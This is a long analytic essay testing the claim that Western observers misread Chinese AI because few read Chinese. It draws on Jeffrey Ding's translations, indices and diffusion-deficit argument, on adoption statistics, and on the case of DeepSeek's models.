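# Does the West systematically misread Chinese AI developments because of a language gap?

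## Ding's claim that the West misses what is written in Chinese, 2017–2019

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the term "language asymmetry" for a one-way flow of knowledge about artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists in China read what is published in English, but few English-speaking specialists read Chinese sources. Ding, who has translated Chinese writing on AI since 2018, thinks this is one reason people in the West get Chinese AI wrong. He began making the argument amid excitement over a single government document.

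In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Ding translated its three-stage goals in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). China's AI industry was to be "in line" with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025, and China was to be the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each stage had a target for the gross output of the core AI industry, rising from 150 billion yuan (about $22.5 billion) in 2020 to 1 trillion yuan in 2030. The research firm iiMedia expected output of around 15 billion yuan in 2017, so meeting the 2020 target would require a tenfold rise in three years.

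Many Americans were alarmed. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, and Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, urged Washington to respond with its own national AI strategy. Someone drafting a National Security Council memo on 5G phone networks wrote that China was winning the "algorithm battles". The futurist Amy Webb predicted that "China will dominate the field of AI in 2018", a line that Pandaily quoted in *The Rise of China’s AI as Alibaba and Tencent Fight*. Vanian (2019) was still explaining in April 2019 why readers should be concerned about China's gains, in *Eye on A.I*, a column for the business magazine *Fortune*.

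Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three and kept up his Chinese at weekend classes. As a master's student at Oxford, he joined the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that was looking for interns, preferably ones who knew Chinese. On the McKinsey Global Institute podcast *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalled finding many texts that few Western analysts had digested. One was a 500-page book on AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government think tank. He emailed translated chapters to colleagues, and the emails grew into ChinAI, a weekly newsletter that had passed 360 issues by mid-2026. An issue usually has a full translation of one Chinese article, white paper or blog post. Ding's advice in ChinAI for learning about China is to "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing".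 Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had made the same point years earlier, according to TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019).

The idea that the West systematically misreads Chinese AI because of a language gap contains four claims, and each can fail on its own:

- The asymmetry exists.
- It causes errors, and does not merely sit alongside them.
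- The errors are systematic, meaning that they recur for an identifiable reason.
- Translation would correct them.

It is quite possible that hardly anyone in Washington reads Chinese and that Washington is wrong about China for some other reason.

### A year of translating

In April 2019 the news site TechNode published a version of Ding's review of his year's translations. Ding wrote that Chinese outlets translated and analysed major developments in Western AI within a day or two, such as a report on malicious uses of AI, any breakthrough at DeepMind or OpenAI, and an opinion piece by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. He attributed this speed to fierce competition among China's science and technology media, some of which he thought were outpacing their Western counterparts in content and scale.

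English readers had nothing like this. In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Ding compared them to a German trying to follow Silicon Valley through *Der Spiegel*. The magazine might have three good people covering it, but nobody who cared about Silicon Valley would rely on the magazine alone.

This is testimony from one well-placed person. The review has no count of Western analysts who read Chinese, and no figure for how often Western reports cite Chinese sources. Either would be better evidence than an impression of turnaround times. The gap also depends on the kind of writing. Chinese researchers present a good deal of work in English. At the 2015 meeting of AAAI, a leading AI conference, they gave about a fifth of the presentations, second only to researchers from the United States. English-only readers missed mainly the trade press, policy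 commentary and talk from inside companies.

Western observers "consistently overinflate" Chinese capabilities, Ding wrote, in part because they misunderstand what Chinese companies are doing at the technical level. He quoted a headline of the time, "China's tech giants spending more on AI than Silicon Valley". His best example is an essay about one of those giants, Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. Li Guofei, a well-known Chinese investor with friends inside Tencent, published the essay on 13 August 2018 and called for a total rethink of the company's strategy. Tencent had far more user data than its rival Toutiao, Li wrote, yet its algorithms still produced "a very imprecise profile of users", because each department treated customer data as its private property. WeChat's advertising algorithms belonged to a department that had no access to the WeChat team's data, he added,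 and engineers who worked solely on improving algorithms were "pitifully few".

Li's account undercuts the argument, popular at the time, that China would win at AI because it had the most data. A company cannot train its algorithms on data that another department will not share.

The essay was widely read in China, where one site that reposted it counted more than 34,000 views in a week. Ding translated it in full, and Asia Times picked it up from ChinAI, getting Li's name slightly wrong. Four days after Li's essay came out, the Bloomberg columnist Tim Culpan argued in a piece reprinted by TechCentral that Tencent's troubles ran deeper than many realised. He discussed falling margins, unstable investment gains, rising content costs and tighter rules on payments. Although he was a sceptical specialist writing in English about Tencent's structural problems, he did not mention the scattered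 data and missing engineers that Chinese readers were reading about that week. The omission illustrates Ding's claim well, although Culpan was writing for investors about profits and may have thought the data beside the point.

English coverage soon followed, however. After Li's essay, the South China Morning Post's exclusive *Tencent seeks to kill silo culture that gave it WeChat* reported that executives had told staff the company had to get rid of its silos to succeed in AI. That supports half of Li's account, but the only sources for the shortage of engineers are still Li's unnamed friends. The hosts of Pandaily's *Has Tencent Lost Its Mojo?* discussed another viral Chinese-language critique, "Tencent Has No Dream", in English a week after it came out.

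An English-language article also gave good reason to doubt the headline about spending. Around November 2017, John Choi, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, said there was "still a huge gap" between the research spending of Chinese internet companies and that of their global peers, though he meant all research and development, not AI alone. His remark appeared in the South China Morning Post's *Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent initiatives will help China ‘aggressively’ narrow AI gap*, but the headline alone would have given readers the opposite impression.

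### Four beliefs and an index

Ding had made the broader case a year earlier in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which disputed four beliefs about Chinese AI. The first was that China's AI push began with the 2017 plan. Ding pointed out that the central government had listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks in a 2016 plan, and that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council issued the 2017 plan. The second was that Beijing runs Chinese AI from the top as a single body. Ding described ministries fighting over the policy until fifteen offices shared it, while companies and local governments pursued their own interests. He drew largely on the Tencent book to answer the third belief, that nobody in China discusses AI ethics or safety. He built an index to address the fourth, that China was winning an AI arms race.

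The AI Potential Index is an estimate of a country's share of the world's total AI capability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ding found one or more measures for each of four drivers of AI development. He expressed every measure as a share of the world total, averaged the measures within each driver, and then averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

| Driver | Measures | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
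| Hardware | Share of semiconductor production; funding of makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | Number of AI experts; presentations at AAAI | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; investment in them, 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

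China leads only on data, which the index measures crudely. Ding later told Wiblin and Harris that his colleagues had debated whether to release the index, and that the number of mobile phone users has no real bearing on who will be ahead in, say, self-driving cars. But the crude measure works in China's favour. Without the data driver, China scores about 16 and the United States about 42. Ding estimated that data would have to matter over four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to draw level, and his own figures imply a little more than five times.

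The investment figures are less reliable. Ding used an estimate of $2.6 billion for Chinese AI firms and $17.2 billion for American ones. A Chinese report that he also cites, from the data company IT Juzi and a Tencent institute, gives $9.6 billion and $14.8 billion. With those figures, China rises to 19 while the US stays at 33, which is closer to three-fifths than to "about half".

A more serious problem is that the index measures a single moment, while many of the people Ding was answering were making forecasts. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that China is already winning than against the claim that it will win by 2030. Ding's own data show rapid change, with Chinese start-ups' share of the world's AI start-up funding rising from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017.

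Little of this required Chinese. Three of the eight measures come from the IT Juzi report, but the most lopsided comparison, 4% of world semiconductor production against 50%, comes from the US government's International Trade Administration. An American who believed in 2018 that China was winning could have looked up the chip figures in English, so a shortage of translators doesn't explain the mistake.

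Reading Chinese was much more useful for finding out what Chinese strategists thought. Many Western observers assumed that Beijing had gained an early lead with its national plan, but the Tencent book called the United States "undoubtedly the forerunner" in AI research. Ding told Wiblin and Harris that Chinese writers generally felt behind because the Obama White House had issued three papers on AI in 2016. There were also clear, if minor, translation errors. Some English reports translated the plan's output targets as "market size", when the Chinese term means gross output, which includes sales between industries as well as sales to final users.

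### Other causes of the hype

Ding thought the language gap was only one cause of Western misreading. In the 2019 review, he also blamed media sensationalism and interest groups that deliberately overestimate China. He told Wiblin and Harris that agencies have an incentive to say they are falling behind, because it helps them argue for more money. He also thought some Western observers projected their worst fears onto China. They pictured its social credit system as an all-seeing AI, but researchers who had studied the system found blacklists and credit scoring, and no machine learning yet.

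People also misjudge Chinese AI by using bad measures. Three months after his warning about China's gains, Vanian interviewed Ding for a second column, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Some reports had China ahead of the US in its number of AI patents and papers. Ding objected that researchers outside China cite the American ones more often, which suggests that the Chinese ones may be of lesser quality. Commentators also made much of a Chinese database of over a billion facial images, but Vanian noted that the FBI had access to more than 640 million, according to a US government audit. The original claims left out these comparisons, which do not depend on knowing Chinese.

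The 2017 plan is the hardest case to explain by a language gap. A full English translation was available from New America, a Washington think tank, by March 2018. Yet in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Ding still traced part of the overestimation of Chinese AI to the plan, because many Western observers had assumed that a country which made AI a priority must already be a leader in it. A better translation would not have prevented that mistake.

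The mistakes about capability that Ding collected in these years tended to be overestimates, whereas ignorance alone should produce errors in both directions. The pursuit of headlines and budgets would explain this tendency. Language might also contribute indirectly, if official plans and company announcements reach English readers while insiders' complaints stay in Chinese. The Tencent episode fits that pattern, but it is only one episode. The later surprise over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, came from an underestimate, so a tendency towards hype cannot fully explain Western misreadings.

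### What a translator picks

Ding himself chooses much of what is translated in ChinAI. In one 2025 issue, he previewed ten recent articles that interested him and let readers vote on which to translate next, with paying subscribers' votes counting slightly more. He says he likes "unsexy" topics. When ChinAI passed 10,000 subscribers in 2022, he warned its readers that newsletters with one dominant voice can do harm if they grow too big.

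A translator who thinks the West overrates China and likes unglamorous detail will probably find many accounts of muddled departments and disappointed founders. Two of the ten articles in the 2025 issue fit this pattern. One described a developer whose AI product had tens of thousands of users but fewer than ten paying subscribers, and the other described managers whose AI tools had not made anyone more productive. But another article profiled the only Chinese supplier for a new Nvidia power system, so the selection was not entirely negative. Li's essay was not obscure, and Ding remarked that many Chinese sites were reposting it to get page views. A reader who relies on viral Chinese essays therefore replaces Western sensationalism with Chinese sensationalism.

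Chinese sources have gaps too. Ding told Wiblin and Harris that foreign correspondents get stories that China's censored media cannot supply, and that "some of the best stuff is still in English". His reading on Chinese AI was then about 60% Mandarin and 40% English. The *China x AI Reference List* (2025) warns that a deep understanding of the field is very hard to reach even for people who know Chinese and have lived in China.

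## Ding's case that adoption matters more than invention, 2020–2026

Ding's 2018 index counted chips, experts, start-ups and investment, but it did not measure how many Chinese factories, hospitals or shops were using AI, which he later came to see as the more important question. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) told a congressional commission on China that analysts focus on innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new technology first. He said they neglect diffusion capacity, its ability to spread a technology through its own economy once it exists anywhere. He pointed out that the commission's 2022 report to Congress used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice.

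Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it invents well but spreads technology badly. Judging such a country by its inventions overstates its strength, because the economic gains come when ordinary businesses use a technology, whether or not they invented it. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

He thinks this matters most for general-purpose technologies, which are useful across most of the economy. Electricity raised productivity only after manufacturers reorganised their factories around it, and AI may need similar adjustments in hundreds of industries. In an interview with the podcast host Kaiser Kuo, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), Ding said that leading countries win by connecting "their Silicon Valleys and their Iowa Cities". Schools and training programmes make this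 connection by giving large numbers of ordinary engineers the skills to work with the new technology.

Ding's main historical example of a diffusion deficit, in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), is the Soviet Union. For example, it was early to adopt continuous casting, which draws molten steel out as one long strand. This saves fuel and wastes less steel than the older method of pouring ingots, then reheating and rolling them. Yet by 1980 Soviet plants cast only 10.7% of their output this way, against 59% in Japan.

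In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding recalls that American policymakers of the time were preoccupied with the Soviet Union producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. By 1970 the Soviet Union also spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. But at least one American agency, the CIA, was already looking at adoption. It had concluded in 1969 that no major branch of Soviet industry matched the average technology in use in America or Western Europe.

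### Measuring the deficit

To find out whether China has the same problem, Ding took the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, and sorted its indicators into two groups. He counted the quality of a country's top three universities as innovation, for instance, and links between universities and businesses as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States.

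By this method the United States also has a diffusion deficit, of 15 places to China's 33. Ding's case therefore depends on the size of China's gap, which several features of the method could inflate. A country of 1.4 billion people can fairly easily produce three excellent universities and three companies with huge research budgets, but its size helps much less in linking the average university to the average business. Comparing China with America, which is also large, removes only some of this bias. Averaging ranks is crude too, because a fall from 60th to 70th counts as much as a fall from 5th to 15th, however small the real difference. Ding also decided himself which measures counted as diffusion and which as innovation. He could have put university–business links under innovation, because companies and universities also invent things together.

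His other evidence avoids some of these problems, but much of it is old. He often cites an index of access to information technology that ranks China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. The ranking is from a 2017 report, but he was still citing it in the present tense in September 2024. *China's AI Implementation Gap* adds that more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over double the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve how they work.

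Ding also compared how many universities in each country employed at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021 there were 29 in China and 159 in the United States. He treats this as a minimum standard for training average AI engineers, and uses it as a check on raw totals of computer science graduates, which favour China. The quality of training is a sensible concern, but the count leaves out how many students each university teaches, and a lecturer who has never published at a top conference may still be good at teaching people to install and adapt AI models.

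All this is decent evidence that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt the digital technology of the 2010s. It is reasonable to infer that they would also be slow to adopt AI, since companies often run AI through the cloud. But a company that skipped one technology can sometimes jump straight to the next, and Ding acknowledges that latecomers sometimes adopt faster than pioneers.

### "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess"

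Ding's best-known contribution of these years, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), responded to warnings that regulating American AI would hand the lead to China. He wrote it with Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the researcher Jenny Xiao, and the magazine *Foreign Affairs* published it in June 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the Senate the month before that one peril of regulation was that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The entrepreneur Alexandr Wang had called America's position "relatively precarious". Eric Schmidt had said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

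Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that Chinese language models were well behind and relied heavily on foreign research. *Forbes* had written excitedly about WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that a model learns in training) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the total, and more parameters do not by themselves make a model better. Baidu had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples. Of the Chinese models whose chips the three could identify, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese ones.

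They also described a regulatory burden that Altman and Schmidt had left out. Chinese providers had to "dispel rumors" that their products generated, and draft rules would have made developers verify the truth of their training data. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight followed by nine recalls the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

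The article's most quoted judgement, that China trailed by "years, not months", had a thin basis. The article cites Chinese researchers who said the country's models were at least two or three years behind. Two months earlier, Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, had studied 26 Chinese models, and Ding told an interviewer that Chinese labs had taken about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on various benchmarks. Xiao and Ding had excellent access to Chinese insiders, but the insiders estimated a longer lag than the benchmarks showed. A reader who distrusts Western hype might easily over-correct by listening to them.

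The article also concerns innovation capacity, meaning who can build the best models. Evidence that Chinese labs were behind in 2023 is little guide to how well Chinese companies spread technology, and the later success of DeepSeek's models weakens the article's case but not the diffusion argument. If anything, that argument is now more useful to Ding, because he can accept that China innovates well and still doubt that its economy will benefit.

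### Kuo's objection

Kaiser Kuo, who worked at Baidu from about 2013 to 2016, accepts Ding's theory but draws the opposite conclusion about China. In the World Economic Forum's *Why China’s AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, published in June 2025, he argued that China has a "decisive structural advantage" in spreading technology. He wrote that it had quickly rolled out mobile payments, high-speed rail and industrial robots, and was doing the same with AI in customer service, medical triage and tutoring. In cities like Shenzhen, the people who build models work close to the manufacturers who use them, so problems get fixed quickly. Kuo also thought it helped that the Chinese public is far more enthusiastic about technology than Americans are. He called Ding's measure "fairly narrow", describing it as a count of universities with a researcher who had published at one of three AI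 conferences.

That criticism of the tally is fair, but Ding's case also includes the index rankings, cloud computing, small businesses' use of data and the number of papers that company and university researchers write together. In 2023 Ding had already described two of Kuo's examples, mobile payments and high-speed rail, as real successes that were unrepresentative of the wider economy. The two men disagree about industrial robots, which Ding lists among the technologies that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt, based on reports from 2019 and 2020.

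Kuo's evidence has a similar gap, because he gives no adoption rate for AI. He mentions the hundreds of models that developers had submitted to Chinese regulators, but a country could have hundreds of models that few businesses use. Fortune (2026) described in May how ordinary Chinese people had taken up AI tools for all sorts of tasks. This fits Kuo's picture, though a reporter could find enthusiasts in most countries.

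### The adoption figures

Better numbers have since appeared. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI from data on more than a billion Windows devices, adjusted for other kinds of device. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gave Microsoft's figures for both countries. The newsletter China Innovation Watch compared China's official count, from the China Internet Network Information Center, with a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

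| Users of AI | China | US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's estimate, reported in February 2026 | 15.4% of working-age people | 26.3% of working-age people | Campus Technology |
| National figures, late 2025 | 42.8% of the population | 54.6% of working-age adults | China Innovation Watch |

America is ahead in both rows, but its lead in the second is smaller than it looks because the Chinese percentage is a share of the whole population, including children and pensioners. Microsoft's estimate for China is also uncertain because the company has limited coverage of parts of the country, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

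The speed of the change supports Kuo's view. The number of generative AI users in China rose by 353 million in 2025, from about 250 million to 602 million. Their share of the population rose by 25 percentage points, while the American share rose by about 10. By the end of June 2026, China had more than 700 million users, over half its population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

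The United States is a weaker benchmark for AI adoption than Ding's argument assumes. It makes the leading models, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked it only 21st in the world for AI use, at 31.3% of working-age people. It was still 21st in the second quarter, at 33.0%, according to ITHome's Chinese-language report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). MediaPost's English headline about the same study, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), could lead readers to think that American use had stopped growing.

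But Ding's theory is about production, and asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't raise productivity. Three-quarters of Chinese users use AI to answer questions, while about a third use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). The article also reports that over 30% of China's larger manufacturers were using AI by June 2026, which is more relevant to his theory.

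That seems higher than the American rate, but estimates for the United States vary widely, and Benaich (2026) writes in *AI adoption in 2026* that "there is no single AI adoption rate". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and *Fortune* reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the share was about a quarter by December 2026. The Census figure covers businesses of every size in every sector, and small ones use AI less. Other surveys from around the same time gave much higher figures. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 78% of American firms said they used AI when researchers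 questioned senior executives that winter.

Surveys put American firms' use of AI at 18% or 78%, depending on who conducts the survey and who answers it, so a Chinese figure of "over 30%" for one sector cannot show which country is ahead. Ding may still be right that China trails in business adoption, but it has become hard to defend any suggestion that Chinese people in general are slow to take up AI.

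### The all-in-one machines

In early 2025, English-language articles described hospitals, local governments and the Chinese military installing DeepSeek's models, but few explained how they did it. In early 2026, Ding translated a review of the year by the technology outlet Leiphone in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*. The review explained that the usual method was an "all-in-one machine", a box of hardware sold with a DeepSeek model already installed.

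The machines appeared widely at trade shows and in airport advertisements, but four months later hardly anyone was buying them. Some ran only distilled versions of DeepSeek, smaller models trained to imitate the full one. Owners often could not update the software without buying new hardware. Leiphone reported that most vendors wanted quick sales and many buyers wanted publicity for adopting DeepSeek. Other companies enquired but gave up when they realised they had nobody who could maintain the system.

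This closely matches what Ding's theory predicts. The model was excellent and the box was easy to buy, but few engineers could fit it into a hospital's daily work. It is also the best example in this debate of something readers of English missed, because they heard about the installations but not the disappointment.

Still, one product's failure does not mean that Chinese adoption has failed. The number of people using AI more than doubled in the same year, and organisations that gave up on the boxes may have rented access to models through the cloud. American companies also buy technology for show. In his essay on the implementation gap, Ding noted that shallow adoption is not a uniquely Chinese problem and that only 7% of Americans surveyed in 2024 used ChatGPT daily.

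### The dispute with Anthropic

In May 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published *2028*, a paper on competition with China. It predicts transformative AI by 2028 and argues that the United States should tighten export controls on chips now, while it can still secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that military capabilities in particular "will not diffuse slowly", and that a government could put a new model's abilities into the field "in weeks, not years".

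In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding compared Anthropic to evangelicals who keep announcing the end times, and joked that transformative AI is always two years away. His book traced more than ten general-purpose technologies, all of which spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also cited an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising the AI. He argued that if three specialists needed that much adjustment, an entire economy or army would need far more.

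The timescale affects what governments should do. Export controls slow China down today but encourage it to build its own chip industry. That drawback hardly matters if AI will decide the balance of power by 2028, but it may outweigh the benefit if AI takes ten years or more to do so.

Ding's reply is stronger on the economy than on weapons and hacking. Anthropic lists adoption as one of four fronts of the competition, though it considers the intelligence of the models more important. Some uses of AI do not depend on adoption across a whole economy. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government hacking team could presumably move as fast. Ding himself said in his 2023 testimony that his argument was mainly about long-run economic growth and had "less bearing" on other sources of influence,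 including military power.

A deeper objection is that AI may break the historical pattern because, unlike electricity, it can help to improve itself. Ding gives this possibility one sentence, granting that AI could be different if self-improvement speeds up both its development and its spread. A reader who admired his book commented under the post that it was otherwise dismissive of the idea, and called this "an analytical mistake".

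Six months later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave the reader some support. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal data that Anthropic provided. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

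The finding is about invention. Improving models twice as fast does not make hospitals install them twice as fast, and Ding would expect delays like the Friday clean-ups at OpenAI to persist. But better models might take over some of the work of adoption, by writing the software that connects them to a company's records or by maintaining systems for buyers who have no engineers. That would remove the shortage on which Ding's case against China depends. We cannot use the history of electricity to judge how likely this is, and Ding looks too confident about the timescale.

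### Counting and reading

Some of the evidence for a diffusion deficit is in Chinese. Ding's notes cite reports by Alibaba's research institute and the technology outlet Synced on how few businesses had gone digital, and a Xinhua article that named poor exchange between universities and industry as one of five weaknesses in China's AI workforce. His method for counting universities also came from a Chinese report, by Tencent's research institute and a recruitment company. Coverage of the newest figures shows a small language gap too. People's Daily included the share of manufacturers using AI in its Chinese article about the 700 million users, but Xinhua's English story about them left it out.

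Yet the rankings at the centre of his argument are all available in English, and so were the figures on American and Chinese conference papers. He faults analysts for counting patents, papers and start-ups instead of users, and translation would not correct that. The Chinese government faces no language gap, but Ding says it is also preoccupied with invention, as its 2017 goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation suggests.

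Counting the wrong things can also make China look weak. Ding gives the example of the Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who also judged China by its capacity for breakthroughs and concluded in 2020 that it was even less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had been to dominate computing in the 1980s.

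## Whether DeepSeek's rise could have been foreseen, 2023–2026

A costly underestimate of Chinese AI came to light in January 2025. On the 20th, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company with about 150 employees, released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, at a small fraction of the price. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in a day, more than a sixth of its market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an article for Stanford University.

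If a language gap caused the surprise, the important facts about DeepSeek would have been available only in Chinese. People in China and Westerners who read Chinese would have expected R1.

### What was public, and when

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015 and that uses machine learning to trade. Liang rarely talks to journalists, but he gave two long interviews to the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr.

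| Date | What became public | Language |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang's first interview with 36Kr | Chinese |
| May 2024 | The DeepSeek-V2 model and paper | English |
| July 2024 | Liang's second interview with 36Kr | Chinese |
| November 2024 | The newsletter ChinaTalk's translation of the second interview | English |
| December 2024 | The DeepSeek-V3 model and technical report | English |
| January 2025 | The R1 model and paper | English |

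The date of the second interview often causes confusion. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an article for ChinaTalk, dated it to November 2024, when ChinaTalk translated it. The introduction to the translation, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, gives the original date as July. Readers of English therefore waited four months for the interview, but they still had it two months before Nvidia's shares fell.

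### Two ways to make a model cheaper

V2 cost its users one yuan per million tokens (words or parts of words), which 36Kr put at about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The Chinese start-up Zhipu cut one of its prices within five days, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang told 36Kr that he had not meant to start a price war. V2 was cheap mainly because of two techniques that DeepSeek described in its English paper.

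The first, mixture of experts, saves computation. In a conventional language model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token only to the experts it scores highest for that token. Patel and Nishball (2024) report in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that V2 had over 160 experts and routed each token to six. It therefore used only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters, or about 9%, on each token. DeepSeek did not invent this approach, but it divided the experts more finely than usual and added some shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't all have to learn the same general knowledge.

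Multi-head latent attention saves memory. To write a new token, a model uses two sets of numbers for each earlier token. The "keys" determine how relevant that token is, and the "values" carry the information it contributes. The model stores these numbers to avoid calculating them again, but they fill up the chip's memory as the conversation grows. Developers had already tried making parts of the model share keys and values, but this worsened its performance, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

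DeepSeek compressed the keys and values instead of sharing them. The model multiplies its internal representation of each token by a matrix that shrinks it to a short vector. It stores that vector with a small key that records the token's position, then uses two more matrices to rebuild the full keys and values. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory saving at about 93.3%, so the same memory can hold roughly fifteen times as much conversation. Compression is harder to implement than sharing, but Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, explains that it can preserve more of the model's quality for the same saving.

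Anyone who read the paper in mid-2024 could have inferred that DeepSeek was redesigning the core of the language model while most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and that it had used little computing power to train V2. Patel and Nishball estimated that the training took a fifth as much computing power as Llama 3 70B and a twentieth as much as GPT-4. This suggested that American limits on chip exports would hold DeepSeek back less than its number of chips implied.

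The low price also looked sustainable. DeepSeek said a server with eight Nvidia chips could produce over 50,000 tokens a second. Patel and Nishball calculated that such a server would earn up to $50.40 an hour at V2's prices and cost about $15 an hour to run in China. It would earn that much only if customers kept it busy all the time, and by January 2025 SemiAnalysis had come to think that DeepSeek was selling at cost. But DeepSeek would still need a very efficient model to cover its costs at those prices.

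Nobody could have predicted R1 from the V2 paper. V2 was not far behind GPT-4, but GPT-4 was fourteen months old when V2 came out, and OpenAI did not announce o1 until September 2024. Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek matched o1 so quickly because reasoning models were new and the early improvements were cheap. A careful reader in mid-2024 could have expected strong, inexpensive models from DeepSeek, but would have needed luck to guess that the company would match o1 about four months after its announcement.

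### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the alarm in January 2025 was about the estimated $5.576 million cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek calculated in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The cost estimate is based on an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip. Many people concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips than investors had thought.

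The figure covers only the final training of V3. It leaves out salaries, earlier research and all the experiments that DeepSeek ran to settle on a design. Developing latent attention alone took a team several months. The figure is also calculated as if DeepSeek had rented its chips, whereas Patel and colleagues were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Kuo applied the figure to R1 in his World Economic Forum article, but it does not include the further training that DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1.

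DeepSeek's chip count is uncertain. Patel and colleagues believed it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a family that includes the H800 and the weaker H20. Participants at a meeting of Chinese AI specialists that same week thought 50,000 was "definitely not reality" and suggested 10,000 older A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. Reading Chinese does not resolve the disagreement, because the Chinese specialists were also relying on public information.

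DeepSeek had explained in the same report, published in English a month before the crash, that the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments" (tests that remove one part of a design to see what it contributes). The people who misunderstood the cost had not read that passage.

### Who saw it coming

Several people writing in English noticed DeepSeek early. The day after V2's release, Patel and Nishball wrote that "Chinese companies are now competitive as well" and called the paper probably the year's best for the detail it shared. A week after the release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained both of V2's techniques in his newsletter, *Import AI 372* (2024), and wrote that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models", as it already was for electric cars and drones. That summer, DeepSeek's coding model helped prompt a long forum post, *The state of open-source LLMs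 as of summer 2024* (2024). All of this was available to investors. Patel and colleagues later complained that they had been writing about DeepSeek for months and that the American public "has not cared".

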